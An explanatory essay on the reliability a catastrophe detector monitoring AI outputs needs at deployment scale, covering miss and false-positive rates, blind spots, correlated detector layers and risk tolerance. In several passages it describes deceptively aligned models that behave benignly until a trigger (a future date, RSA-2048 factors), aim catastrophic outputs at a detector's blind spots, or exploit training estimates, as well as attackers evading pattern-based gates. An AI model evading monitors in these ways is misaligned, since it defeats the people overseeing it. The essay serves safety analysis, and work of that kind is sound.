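# How Many Nines a Catastrophe Detector Needs at Deployment Scale

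## What a catastrophe detector is and which error rates matter

A catastrophe detector is a system that reads the outputs of an artificial intelligence (AI) model and labels each one as catastrophic or not. An output may be a chat reply, a piece of software or a command the model runs on somebody's computer. The detector is meant to catch the rare output that would lead to large-scale harm, such as a working recipe for a biological weapon. It is usually an AI model itself, because popular models produce far more text than any staff could read.

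Engineers measure reliability in nines. A system that works 99% of the time has two nines, and one that works 99.999% of the time has five. The number of nines a catastrophe detector needs depends on how many outputs it must read, how many of them are catastrophic, and how many misses people will accept. Of these three quantities, only the number of outputs is based on even approximate measurement.

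### The engineering assistant

*Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* gives an exact definition of a catastrophe detector. The 2024 post is from the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on the theory of making AI systems safe. In its scenario, a powerful AI engineering assistant M receives a project description x and suggests an action M(x). Users want help with their projects, but nobody wants M ever to suggest something like a doomsday device.

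The post counts a behaviour as catastrophic if it must never occur in the real world. Destroying all life on Earth qualifies, but a self-driving car hitting a pedestrian, though bad, does not. By extension, a catastrophic output is a single output or action that must never take effect, because it would lead to large-scale harm.

The detector, C, takes the action M(x) and returns 1 if the action is catastrophic and 0 if it is not. (It may need to see x as well, since an action can be hard to judge without the request behind it. The post leaves x out to keep the notation short.) The quantity of interest is then

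P(C(M(x))), with x drawn from D,

the probability that M's response to an input from the distribution D sets off the detector. Much hangs on D. It can stand for the everyday requests of ordinary users, or for the requests of a red team, a group whose job is to provoke the model into bad behaviour. One and the same model will have a different probability on each.

The Alignment Research Center assumes that the detector C has a reasonable chance of catching everything M might produce that people would consider a catastrophe, and that developers can find a useful M that almost never triggers C. The second assumption rules out a detector that flags everything. The first is weaker than it may sound, because "a reasonable chance" is far below five nines. Even so, the Center concedes that nobody yet knows how to build a detector with both properties.

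It instead offers a default design, in which a weaker AI system that developers trust examines the actions of the stronger one, M. The weaker system gets several advantages to make up for its lesser ability. It has more time than M had, so it can examine each part of the action in detail. It can ask M what each part is for and look for inconsistencies in the answers. It can run its own experiments to check M's claims and look for side effects. It can also be conservative, flagging any part of the action it does not understand.

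This may still fail if M is much more capable than its overseer, because M might suggest a catastrophic action that the overseer does not recognise. According to the post, an overseer with a low chance of recognising such actions still provides some signal, because it will catch a few of them. If the overseer has no chance, it provides no signal, and a model that knows this can act catastrophically while appearing benign. A blind spot is a kind of catastrophic output that the detector has no real chance of flagging.

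The design can also fail in the opposite direction. Small, deliberate changes to a picture can make an image classifier mislabel it, and the overseer may have similar weaknesses that lead it to flag some harmless actions as catastrophic. If a well-behaved model produces such actions often enough, false alarms will far outnumber the rare true ones.

### Four results, and the rates that come from them

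Suppose developers test a detector on 1,000 outputs whose true nature they already know, and suppose that 100 of these are catastrophic. No real stream of outputs looks like this, but the round numbers make the definitions easy to follow. A flag is the detector's report that an output is catastrophic, whether or not it is. Each judgement then has one of four results:

| | Truly catastrophic | Truly harmless | Total |
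|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 (caught) | 45 (false flags) | 135 |
| Not flagged | 10 (missed) | 855 (rightly passed) | 865 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The base rate, π, is the share of all outputs that are catastrophic, here 100 in 1,000, or 10%. The miss rate, m, also called the false-negative rate, is the share of catastrophic outputs that the detector fails to flag, here 10 in 100, or 10%. Recall is the share of catastrophic outputs that it does flag, 1 − m, or 90%. The false-positive rate, f, is the share of harmless outputs that it flags, here 45 in 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are catastrophic, here 90 in 135, or 67%.

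The miss rate is a fraction of the catastrophic outputs, and the false-positive rate is a fraction of the harmless ones, so both can stay the same when the mix of outputs changes. Precision is the fraction of flagged outputs that are catastrophic, which depends on the mix, so a detector with decent precision in a test like this one can have very low precision in real use.

With these symbols it is easy to see what P(C(M(x))) measures. It is the probability of a flag, which is not the probability of a catastrophe:

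P(C(M(x))) = π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f.

In the example, the flag rate is 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.135, or 135 flags in 1,000 outputs, while the true base rate is 0.1. The two rates are equal for a perfect detector, but for an imperfect one they are equal only if the number of misses happens to equal the number of false flags.

The number of nines is −log10 of an error rate. A miss rate of 10% gives one nine, a miss rate of 0.001% (10^-5) gives five, and each further nine means ten times fewer errors. A claim that a detector has five nines is meaningless unless the error rate is specified. Overall accuracy is a particularly bad choice. The detector in the table classifies 945 of 1,000 outputs correctly, and one that never flags anything would classify 900 correctly. If one output in a billion were catastrophic, the detector that never flags anything would have nine nines of accuracy but miss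 every catastrophe. The nines of the miss rate therefore matter most for safety.

Quoting the miss rate alone doesn't help either. Most detectors score each output and flag those above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false flags, and at the extreme the detector flags everything, with m = 0 and f = 1. The conservative overseer in the default design also accepts more false flags to reduce misses when it flags whatever it does not understand.

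A test only estimates the miss rate m. A detector that missed 10 of 100 catastrophic outputs may have been somewhat lucky, so its true miss rate could be higher than 10%. The upper confidence bound is the highest error rate still compatible with the test result at a stated confidence, usually 95%. For 10 misses in 100, it is about 16%.

The other caution is that m is an average over kinds of catastrophe, so two very different detectors could produce the same table. One has a 90% chance of catching any catastrophic output, while the other always catches nine kinds out of ten and never catches the tenth. The two perform alike against users who stumble on catastrophic outputs at random, but the second detector's miss rate is 100% against a user or a model that has found its blind spot.

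### Before the output takes effect, after it, or only in training

The consequences of a miss depend on where the detector sits. A blocking detector checks each output before it takes effect and stops any it flags. If it misses a catastrophic output, that output takes effect. If it flags a harmless one, a user loses an answer or an agent stops halfway through a task.

Blocking requires a verdict on every output, reached quickly and with little compute. The Alignment Research Center assumes that its own detector would need too much compute for this. In its default design, the overseer takes longer than the model, interrogates it and runs experiments, which uses more compute than producing the output. According to the post, blocking could itself be catastrophic in a high-stakes situation with no safe action to fall back on. For example, a model steering a power grid through an emergency cannot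 simply stop.

A reviewing detector reads outputs after they have taken effect and passes its flags to people. It can be slower and more thorough, and its operator can run it on a sample. But even a flawless detector that reads one output in ten has a miss rate of 90% over the whole stream. A correct flag may also come too late, so a reviewing detector prevents only those catastrophes that leave time to step in. Someone who obtains instructions for a weapon still needs time to build it, so a flag the next day may be very useful, whereas a command that destroys a hospital's records does its damage in seconds.

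The engineering assistant's detector is neither of these types. Developers use it only while they train and test M. A miss at this stage harms no one directly, but the tendency it missed can survive training. The post's main concern is a deceptively aligned model, a malign system that pretends to be benign until it has a real opportunity to cause harm. To expose such a model, the detector only has to catch some of its slips, so a detector used in training may need fewer nines than one that guards live traffic.

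### How many outputs there are

The volume, N, is the number of outputs that the detector must judge in a stated period, here a year. The best public guide to its size is OpenAI's ChatGPT. Digital Trends' *OpenAI lifts the lid on ChatGPT's daily prompt count* reported that daily prompts had risen from 1 billion in December 2024 to more than 2.5 billion. At that rate, about 29,000 messages arrive every second, according to the United Nations University's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*. OpenAI's latest daily total, from August 2025, is above 3 billion, with 700 million people using ChatGPT each week, according to Newsio's *OpenAI's ChatGPT to hit 700 million weekly users* (2025).

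OpenAI has published more statistics since then, but its *Signals individual data* (2026), updated in October, breaks messages down by topic, country and age without giving a total, and it excludes business accounts and the coding agent Codex. A rough update can instead start from the number of weekly users, which chief executive Sam Altman put at 1.2 billion at the company's developer conference in September 2026 (Engadget, *OpenAI Dev Day 2026*, 2026). If each user sends as many messages as in August 2025, that makes about 5 billion a day. The true number could well be higher, because people write more as they get used to the product. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) found that users send 50% more messages a day six months after signing up.

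A volume of 2.5 billion messages a day comes to 0.9 trillion a year, 3 billion to 1.1 trillion, and 5 billion to 1.8 trillion. A trillion outputs a year (N = 10^12) is therefore a fair round figure for one very large chatbot in 2025, but a low one for the same chatbot in late 2026.

Chat is also only part of the traffic, because companies send requests to models directly from their own software. Providers measure that use in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes. Google's *Q2 2026 earnings call* (2026) reported that its model interfaces processed about 22 billion tokens a minute in July 2026. Search Engine Roundtable's *Alphabet Google Ad Revenue Up 10.5%* (2026) quoted Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, as saying that the rate had reached nearly 32 billion by October, more than four times the level of a year before. At the October rate, the interfaces would process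 1.7 × 10^16 tokens a year. If an average request used 10,000 tokens, which is a guess, Google's interfaces alone would handle 1.7 × 10^12 requests a year.

The guess raises the problem of what counts as an "output". A chat reply is an obvious unit, but an agent that works for hours on a piece of software may take hundreds of actions, and one can count the whole task as a single output or each action as one. Agents are no longer a minor use of these systems. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Hits 1 Billion Active Users, 2 Million Businesses* reported OpenAI's statement that work through Codex makes up 99.8% of its weekly output tokens "across the company", which may refer only to use by its own staff.

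The choice of unit has little effect on the number of catastrophes but a large effect on the number of false flags. If we split each task into 100 actions, and one action in a catastrophic task does the harm, N rises a hundredfold and π falls a hundredfold. Their product Nπ, the expected number of catastrophic outputs in a year, stays the same. But the detector now has about a hundred times as many harmless items it could wrongly flag. Splitting tasks this finely can also hide a catastrophe if the danger lies in the sequence of actions and no single action looks dangerous.

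### Why nobody knows the base rate

To measure π, one would count the truly catastrophic outputs and divide by N. But when catastrophic behaviour is very rare, the Alignment Research Center points out, even billions of samples might not contain a case. Suppose that π is 10^-9 and that developers inspect 100 million outputs before release. They have about a 90% chance of seeing no catastrophe, yet a year of use at N = 10^12 would produce about 1,000. Some methods try to estimate such probabilities without observing a case, but the Center reported that its own had not yet beaten established sampling techniques.

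Live traffic is large enough to contain catastrophes, but people cannot read a trillion outputs to find them, so the count has to come from a detector. That count leaves out the catastrophes the detector misses and includes the outputs it wrongly flags. Correcting it requires the miss rate, which is itself in doubt. If the detector has a blind spot, the catastrophes that fall into it are not counted, however many there are.

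There is also no reason to expect π to stay constant. Users find requests that no red team tried, and some of them search for harmful outputs with more resources than the developers had. π depends even more on the model. According to the post, catastrophic actions are complicated, so a benign system will not take them by chance, whereas a deceptive one will sometimes choose them. On that view, π has no natural value to discover, and it could be close to zero for one model and far higher for its successor. A deceptive successor could also keep its rate low enough to get through training but high enough that it would eventually act in deployment.

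Any value of π is therefore an assumption, including the running example's 10^-9, or one catastrophic output in a billion. With N = 10^12, that value implies 1,000 catastrophic outputs a year. A reader who finds this far too high can use π = 10^-12 instead, which implies one a year.

The last number is the tolerated rate, t, the expected number of missed catastrophic outputs per year that people decide is acceptable. The running example uses t = 0.01, or an average of one miss every hundred years.

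## From query volume to a required miss rate

Angell, Singhal and colleagues note in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that even rare worst-case behaviours will occur when people query a model billions of times a day. The base rate and the query volume give the expected number of catastrophic outputs per year. That number and the tolerated rate t determine the highest miss rate a detector may have.

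### The formula

Of the Nπ catastrophic outputs in a year, the detector misses a share m, so the expected number of misses is Nπm. This number must not exceed t:

Nπm ≤ t, and therefore m ≤ t/(Nπ).

Logarithms turn the limit into nines:

nines needed = −log10 m = log10 N + log10 π − log10 t.

In the running example, N = 10^12 and π = 10^-9 give 1,000 catastrophic outputs a year. With t = 0.01, the detector may miss an average of 0.01 catastrophic outputs a year, or one in 100,000, so m = 10^-5. Taking logarithms gives the same answer, 12 − 9 + 2 = 5 nines.

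An average of 0.01 misses a year does not tell us directly how likely a year without any miss is. If misses occur independently of one another, their number very nearly follows a Poisson distribution, the standard distribution for counts of rare independent events. The chance of a year without a miss is then

exp(−Nπm).

For the running example, the chance of a year without a miss is exp(−0.01), or about 99%. The chance of no misses falls to 90% over ten years and 37% over a century, so a detector that averages one miss every hundred years still has a 63% chance of at least one miss within a century. A detector with three nines would miss one catastrophic output a year on average and have a 37% chance of no misses in a given year. With two nines, it would average ten misses a year, and that chance would fall to about 1 in 22,000.

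Real misses are unlikely to be fully independent, because users share tricks that work and some try again until they succeed. When misses cluster, the average stays at Nπm, but more years pass without a miss, and the years that do have misses have more of them on average.

Uncertainty about m itself affects the calculation more. Suppose engineers are 99% sure that m is 10^-5, but there is a 1% chance that it is 10^-2. The expected number of misses is then 0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.11 a year, eleven times the tolerated rate. Nearly all of it comes from the 1% chance that the engineers are wrong. To bring that part below 0.01, they would have to reduce their chance of being wrong to less than one in a thousand, which would be hard to do with any test.

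### How volume, base rate and tolerance trade off

A tenfold change in any of the three inputs moves the requirement by exactly one nine. The top row of the table is the running example, and each of the other rows changes one input.

| Outputs a year (N) | Base rate (π) | Catastrophic outputs a year (Nπ) | Tolerated misses a year (t) | Highest miss rate (m) | Nines needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
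| 10^12 | 10^-9 | 1,000 | 0.01 | 10^-5 | 5 |
| 10^12 | 10^-12 | 1 | 0.01 | 10^-2 | 2 |
| 10^12 | 10^-6 | 1,000,000 | 0.01 | 10^-8 | 8 |
| 10^9 | 10^-9 | 1 | 0.01 | 10^-2 | 2 |
| 10^13 | 10^-9 | 10,000 | 0.01 | 10^-6 | 6 |
| 10^12 | 10^-9 | 1,000 | 1 | 10^-3 | 3 |
| 10^12 | 10^-9 | 1,000 | 10^-4 | 10^-7 | 7 |

Query volume is the easiest input to estimate. Public figures probably place it within a factor of ten for a large provider, which adds about one nine of uncertainty. But volume can grow quickly. If it rises fourfold in a year, as the token traffic through Google's model interfaces recently did, the requirement rises by 0.6 of a nine, so a detector that just met its target one year would fall short the next.

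The base rate matters far more, because nobody has measured it. If π is 10^-12, the detector needs two nines, which many classifiers reach on ordinary tasks. If π is 10^-6, it needs eight. π can also change suddenly. In the 2025 talk *Low probability estimation*, Hilton of the Alignment Research Center explained that rare failures can become much more likely when a model's inputs change, as with a deceptive model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. For such a model, any estimate of π made before 2032 would be useless afterwards. If π rose a thousandfold, the detector would need three more nines.

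The formula also allows developers to improve the model instead of the detector. Rearranged, it reads

(−log10 π) + (−log10 m) ≥ log10 N − log10 t.

The terms on the left are the nines of the model's own behaviour and the nines of the detector. In the running example the right-hand side is 14, with nine from the model and five from the detector. Each extra nine in the model means the detector needs one fewer. If the model alone reached 14 nines, a base rate of 10^-14, it would need no detector.

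This exchange is one for one only if better training removes the same proportion of the catastrophic outputs the detector would catch as of those it would miss. Suppose a detector misses 1% of a model's 1,000 catastrophic outputs a year, flagging 990 and missing 10. Developers then train the model on the flagged outputs, which eliminates nine-tenths of the 990 but none of the 10 they never saw. The model now produces 109 catastrophic outputs a year, a gain of almost a full nine. But the detector still misses 10 a year, so its miss rate has risen from 1% to about 9%, which cancels the model's gain.

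### The floor set by blind spots

Suppose that a share s of catastrophic outputs falls into the detector's blind spots, and that the detector misses a share m₀ of the rest. Its overall miss rate is

m = s + (1 − s)m₀,

which is at least s, however small m₀ becomes. A blind spot that covers 1% of catastrophic outputs therefore caps the detector at two nines. In the running example it lets through ten catastrophic outputs a year, a thousand times the tolerated rate, even if the detector never makes a mistake on anything else.

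Five nines require s to be below 10^-5. With 1,000 catastrophic outputs a year, a blind spot of that size would produce one case a century, so developers could not expect to find it by waiting for cases. They would have to think of the kind of catastrophe in advance and test for it.

A detector's miss rate can vary widely between domains, as an experiment with ordinary dangerous commands shows. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) tested several gates, which are programs that check each action an AI agent proposes before the agent carries it out. The test set contained 1,119 labelled actions, 560 of which a gate should block. One gate, a set of 174 text patterns, missed 13.4% of the 560. But it missed 52.9% of the harmful actions in one of the test set's three collections, which covered cloud credentials, databases and software supply chains, because its patterns did not target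 that domain. This collection held only 16% of the harmful actions but about 60% of the misses.

These patterns caught nearly half of the harmful actions in their weak area, so the blind spot was only partial. But the 13.4% average depended on how many cases Yang happened to include from each collection. The share s likewise depends on who is causing the catastrophes, and once an attacker or a deceptive model aims for the blind spot, the detector's catch rate falls below one nine.

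### Why two detectors rarely multiply

One way to gain nines is to run two detectors and act if either flags an output. The pair misses a catastrophic output only if both detectors miss it. If each misses 1% of catastrophic outputs and their misses are independent, the pair misses 0.01 × 0.01 = 10^-4 of them, so two detectors with two nines each have four nines together.

Now suppose that a tenth of each detector's misses have a cause that makes the other miss too. These shared misses contribute 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 to the joint miss rate. Each detector also misses a further 0.9% independently, and these misses coincide by chance at a rate of 0.009² ≈ 0.00008. The joint miss rate is therefore about 0.0011, or roughly three nines, one fewer than if all the misses were independent. Reliability engineers call the shared fraction, here a tenth, the beta factor.

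For detectors with miss rates m₁ and m₂, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, give the exact joint rate in terms of the correlation ρ between their misses:

m₁m₂ + ρ√(m₁(1 − m₁)m₂(1 − m₂)).

With both miss rates at 1% and ρ = 0.1, the formula again gives about 0.0011. With ρ = 0, it reduces to multiplying the two miss rates. Two detectors that each miss one catastrophe in 1,000 would have six nines together if they were independent. Even five nines would require a correlation below about 0.01.

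Adding detectors does not reduce the misses from a cause that defeats all of them. If ten detectors each miss 1% and all share the same tenth of their misses, the stack still has a joint miss rate of about 0.1%.

Yang found that the correlation between real detectors depends on how they work. Two language models acting as judges each missed 10.5% of the harmful actions. If their misses were independent, both would have missed the same 1.1% of actions, but both missed 5.2%, or 29 of 560. The second judge therefore added 0.3 of a nine, where an independent one would have added a whole nine. By contrast, 1.3% of the actions got past both the text patterns and one judge, close to the 1.4% expected if their misses were independent. Results were similar with a judge from another vendor, so the main difference seems to be between pattern matching and language models, and buying from several suppliers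 may do little.

How well a detector performed on its own was a poor guide to what it added to other detectors. Adding a set of cloud rules to the pattern matcher cut its own miss rate by a fifth, but the new rules caught no harmful action that any combination of three judges had missed.

Yang's result for the mixed pair is encouraging but limited. On a harder outside collection, where every gate missed most cases, the misses of patterns and judges were only about midway between independence and complete overlap. The experiment also didn't test anyone adapting their actions to get past the gates. An attacker who knows the patterns can write a command that matches none of them, leaving only the judge to catch it.

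Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards around small open models against adaptive attacks, using 100 harmful requests and optimising the prompts against each safeguard. Requests that got past one safeguard tended to get past the others. However, two separate runs of the same attack against a model with no safeguards agreed about as closely, with a correlation of 0.62. Some requests are easier to push through than others, and the experiment could not show whether the safeguards shared weaknesses beyond that. The reason for the overlap hardly matters to a developer who wants to multiply miss rates, because in every comparison with enough data to tell, the rate the researchers calculated from separately measured safeguards was lower than the rate at which attacks got through the assembled stack.

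The correlation may also grow as the models improve. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models' errors are correlated, and considerably more so among accurate models and among models from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that errors become more similar as capability rises. Better judges would then have lower miss rates individually, but combining them would help less. Both results come from general question answering rather than catastrophe detection, so the size of the effect on a detector is unknown.

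Aircraft engineers have dealt with shared failures for decades. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) warns manufacturers that calculations often assume failures are independent when they may not be. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024) therefore calls for specific studies of events that could disable several systems at once, such as a fault in one system that damages others nearby. Developers of layered detectors could do the equivalent by measuring how often the layers miss the same outputs, as Yang did, and reporting that rate instead of the product of the layers' separate miss rates.

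### Does a detector used in training need fewer nines?

The Alignment Research Center asks only for a detector with a reasonable chance of catching each catastrophe, because it wants to use the detector to train the model M, not to guard live traffic. In its proposal, *Competing with sampling*, developers build the detector C, perhaps from several language models that investigate an output at length. One optimisation process then searches for a distribution D of inputs on which M sets off C as often as possible, while another adjusts M to set off C as rarely as possible.

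A detector with low recall can still work here. Let r be its recall on the kind of catastrophe it recognises least well. If M produces catastrophes at a rate π on D, then C raises flags at a rate of at least πr. It follows that

π ≤ P(C(M(x)))/r,

so developers who can make the flag rate small enough have put a limit on the catastrophe rate, even with a poor detector. In a comment thread under the Center's original post, *Do you think that catastrophe detectors will be large neural networks?*, a reply in defence of the plan suggested that a one-in-a-million chance of catching any particular catastrophe would be enough.

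The same inequality shows that a lower recall requires a lower flag rate. If no detector monitors the live traffic, the running example requires π to be at most t/N = 10^-14. Developers would then have to get the flag rate below 10^-15 with r = 0.1, and below 10^-20 with r = 10^-6. The detector needs fewer nines, but someone must establish a flag rate too small to measure by running samples. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) proposes estimating the rate from the structure of the model. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* describes a pipeline in which developers estimate the probability of catastrophic failure and then train the model until the estimate is acceptably small. The bound applies only to inputs in D, and live traffic may contain others.

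The argument is simpler when the aim is to expose a deceptive model, because catching one slip is enough. If the model slips 30 times during testing and the detector has a 10% chance of catching each slip, the chance of catching at least one is 96%. If the detector has only a one-in-a-million chance of catching each slip, the model would have to slip about three million times for a similar chance, so here too such a detector is useful only with an estimate that does not rely on observed cases.

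The Center names two serious exceptions. One is a kind of catastrophe that the detector can never recognise. In the inequality, r is the recall on the kind of catastrophe the detector catches least often, so a blind spot makes r zero, and the inequality then puts no limit on π. For limiting π, a detector that catches 99.999% of catastrophes on average but has one blind spot is worse than a detector with a one-in-a-million chance of catching each kind. On live traffic, the first detector would be better unless somebody exploited the blind spot.

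Training penalises only the catastrophes that C recognises, so it can also push the model towards the blind spot. A commenter in the same thread objected that if C is too weak to train against directly, it will also be too weak to train against through an estimate. The person who replied agreed that the detector must be reasonably robust. *Low Probability Estimation*, a critique by a former researcher at the Center, adds that training could exploit the estimate itself, lowering the number while the danger remains. It also repeats an old example from Paul Christiano, who founded the Center, in which a model behaves well until it sees the prime factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number whose factors nobody has published. Developers cannot put those factors into D, so even an accurate estimate would be astronomically small, and training would leave the model's plan to misbehave intact.

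To deal with blind spots, the Alignment Research Center intends to make C good enough that M could fool it only on purpose, and then to build another detector for outputs that C passes for an unusual reason. But one of the Center's researchers reports, in an account of its current agenda, that nobody has turned this hope into a well-defined mathematical conjecture and that the work is mostly on hold. Without this plan, the Center's argument has to assume there are no blind spots, the same assumption that limits a detector on live traffic.

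The other exception is a harmless output that the detector wrongly flags. Suppose a deceptive model acts catastrophically in one output in a billion, and C catches one in a million of those outputs. True flags then appear once in 10^15 outputs. If harmless outputs trigger C more often than that, its flags cannot distinguish the deceptive model from a benign one. A detector with very low recall therefore needs an even lower false-positive rate. A recall of 10% would relax the limit to about one false flag in 10^10 outputs, and a red team that provoked the model into acting catastrophically more often would relax it further. The problem is milder in training because M can learn to avoid harmless outputs that trigger C, though this makes M somewhat less useful.

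The Center's argument is therefore sound for a detector that helps developers find or remove a model's dangerous tendencies, provided the detector has some chance of catching each kind of catastrophe. It does not lower the requirement for a detector that screens live traffic. Developers who train a model against C should be wary of relying on C to screen its traffic afterwards, because the catastrophes that remain after training will mostly be ones C misses.

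### Who decides how many misses are acceptable

Choosing t means deciding how much risk people should bear, so t cannot be measured. Other industries have had to make the same decision. The best known example is civil aviation's limit for a catastrophic failure, 10^-9 per flight hour, and the FAA guidance describes its origin.

In the 1960s, British regulators were preparing to certify Concorde, the supersonic airliner. They put the existing rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours, or 10^-6. They roughly estimated that a tenth of these accidents came from the design of aircraft systems, which gave a limit of 10^-7 for all such causes together. Checking every hazard against a collective limit was impractical, so they assumed that an aircraft had no more than 100 possible catastrophic system failures and gave each an equal share of the limit, or 10^-9 per flight hour.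 Regulators have kept this number because aircraft designed under it, together with other rules, have proved acceptably safe in service.

One of those other rules forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, whatever its probability. The FAA also does not accept the 10^-9 figure alone if experience suggests that the failure can happen, and it does not treat that figure as a goal for the accident rate. A similar rule against single failures could be useful for AI. A missed catastrophe normally takes two failures, one by the model and one by the detector, but a single cause produces both failures if a deceptive model chooses an output because it predicts that the detector will pass it.

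How strict aviation's 10^-9 limit is depends on its unit. Applied per output, it would permit 1,000 missed catastrophes a year at 10^12 outputs a year. The running example's t = 0.01 amounts to 10^-14 per output.

British nuclear regulation treats a risk of death above 10^-4 per plant-year as unacceptable and one below 10^-6 as broadly acceptable, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). If a government applied those values to t, the running example would require seven nines at the upper limit and nine at the lower. Either value makes t = 0.01 look lenient. The comparison is loose, because t counts missed outputs and some of them might do no harm, for instance if someone obtained a weapon recipe but failed to build the weapon. However, a catastrophic output could also kill far more people than most industrial accidents.

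AI regulators cannot simply repeat the Concorde calculation, because there is no record of AI catastrophes. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) describes a similar gap where AI takes over decisions that used to require human instinct, such as emergency response and urgent medical triage. These decisions have neither an accident record nor an agreed failure rate, so the process of setting a limit would also have to produce agreement on it. The paper argues that neither engineers nor companies certifying themselves should choose the acceptable failure rate. It found that no major jurisdiction had chosen one as of April 2026.

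For now, companies come closest to setting limits, but their safety frameworks mostly define capability thresholds, which require the company to add safeguards once a model can do some dangerous thing. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) notes that phrases such as "meaningful uplift", for help with biological weapons, identify the right concern but lack the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. Such thresholds determine when a company needs a detector, but not how often the detector may fail. Many companies also judge marginal risk, the risk a model adds to some baseline, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* points out that they use different baselines. A company that compares its model with an already dangerous alternative can justify a larger t.

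*Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) criticises this freedom, arguing that without a socially accepted level of risk, AI companies can use the terms of safety engineering while making claims that nobody can verify. It draws on Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer and pioneer of risk analysis, who held that the risk people accept cannot be separated from how they perceive and evaluate it. On that view, a company's own calculation could inform the choice of t but not settle it.

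One alternative is for outside assessors to estimate each company's risk and for the government to cap it. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) uses a worked example of such a regime from the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters, in which it lowers the probability of catastrophe during the development of much more powerful AI from 75% to about 40%. These figures are judgements made for a scenario. They cover every route to catastrophe, so a detector with t = 0.01 could meet its target while most of the danger came from somewhere else.

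A government would also be better placed than any company to divide the total tolerated miss rate among providers. If ten providers each handle 10^12 outputs a year and each adopts t = 0.01, the public faces an expected 0.1 misses a year, or one a decade. To keep the overall rate at one a century, each provider would have to adopt t = 0.001 and would need a detector with six nines.

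## Why almost every flag is false when catastrophes are rare

A detector that misses only one in 100,000 catastrophic outputs may still flag millions of harmless ones, because the miss rate doesn't measure false positives. When only one output in a billion is catastrophic, even a very small false-positive rate f produces far more false flags than true ones.

### From error rates to precision

In a stream of N outputs, Nπ are catastrophic, and the detector flags a share 1 − m of them. The other N(1 − π) are harmless, and it flags a share f of those. Precision is the number of true flags divided by the number of all flags, so N cancels:

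precision = π(1 − m) / (π(1 − m) + (1 − π)f).

This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence. It is easier to use in the form of odds:

true flags / false flags = π/(1 − π) × (1 − m)/f.

The first factor is the prior odds, the ratio of catastrophic to harmless outputs before the detector is applied. The second is the likelihood ratio, how many times more likely the detector is to flag a catastrophic output than a harmless one.

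ChatGPT produced roughly 2.5 billion outputs a day in 2025. At π = 10^-9, an average of 2.5 of them would be catastrophic, and a detector with perfect recall would flag them all. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a flag rate of 0.05% on live traffic for Anthropic's filters, which block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. If we take this as a realistic false-positive rate (f = 0.05%), the detector would also raise 1.25 million false flags a day. A flag would have a likelihood ratio of 2,000, which raises the odds that an output is catastrophic from one in a billion to one in 500,000. At f = 1%, a figure from Anthropic's self-assessment monitor, there would be 25 million false flags a day.

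| False-positive rate (f) | False flags a day | True flags a day | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 25 million | 2.5 | 1 in 10 million |
| 0.05% | 1.25 million | 2.5 | 1 in 500,000 |
| 10^-6 | 2,500 | 2.5 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 10^-9 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1 in 2 |

Some of the flags behind the 0.05% may be correct under the filters' own rules, because a request can break a weapons rule without leading to a catastrophe. But it is implausible that one chatbot causes a million catastrophes a day, so for a catastrophe detector nearly all of the flag rate counts as f.

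The last row shows the false-positive rate needed for a precision of one half, where true and false flags are equal in number. This rate, f, is about π(1 − m), here 10^-9. The detector therefore needs nines of specificity, the share of harmless outputs it passes, as well as nines of recall. The running example requires five nines of recall, but a precision of one half requires nine nines of specificity, and a precision of 99% requires eleven. A false-positive rate of 0.05% is 3.3 nines of specificity. Better recall would hardly help, since the detector in the table already catches everything.

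Some tests are specific enough for very rare targets. *The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (Pollanen, 2025) gives the chance that a standard DNA profile matches an innocent person as about 10^-12 or less. If police search a database of a million people for one culprit, the prior odds that any given person is the culprit are one in a million. A match with a likelihood ratio of 10^12 raises those odds to a million to one. The weapons filters start from worse odds, and a flag multiplies them by only 2,000.

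On the day in the example, a harmless output has a one in 2,000 (0.05%) chance of being flagged, but a flagged output has a 99.9998% chance of being harmless. Concluding from the first figure that a flag is 99.95% certain to be right confuses these two probabilities, a mistake statisticians call the prosecutor's fallacy.

f is easy to measure because almost all live traffic is harmless. Developers can run a detector on that traffic without acting on the flags, count them, and get a good estimate of f within a day. They have no comparable way to learn the miss rate.

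### What a lower threshold costs

The table shows how many false flags come with each gain in recall, using the same day of 2.5 billion outputs at six thresholds. It assumes that the scores of harmless outputs follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and that the scores of catastrophic outputs follow the same curve shifted up to a mean of 6. This detector is very good, because the average catastrophe scores higher than all but one in a billion harmless outputs. The last column divides the increase in false flags from the row above by the increase in catastrophes caught.

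| Threshold | Recall | False-positive rate (f) | False flags a day | Extra false flags per extra catastrophe caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 50% | 10^-9 | 2.5 | 2 |
| 4.72 | 90% | 1.2 × 10^-6 | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| 3.67 | 99% | 0.012% | 300,000 | 1.3 million |
| 2.91 | 99.9% | 0.18% | 4.5 million | 190 million |
| 2.28 | 99.99% | 1.1% | 28 million | 11 billion |
| 1.74 | 99.999% | 4.1% | 100 million | 330 billion |

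The number of false flags per additional catastrophe caught rises steeply for two reasons. Each time the threshold is lowered, it moves closer to where most harmless outputs score, and fewer catastrophes are left to catch. To reach the five nines of the running example, this detector has to flag 4% of all traffic.

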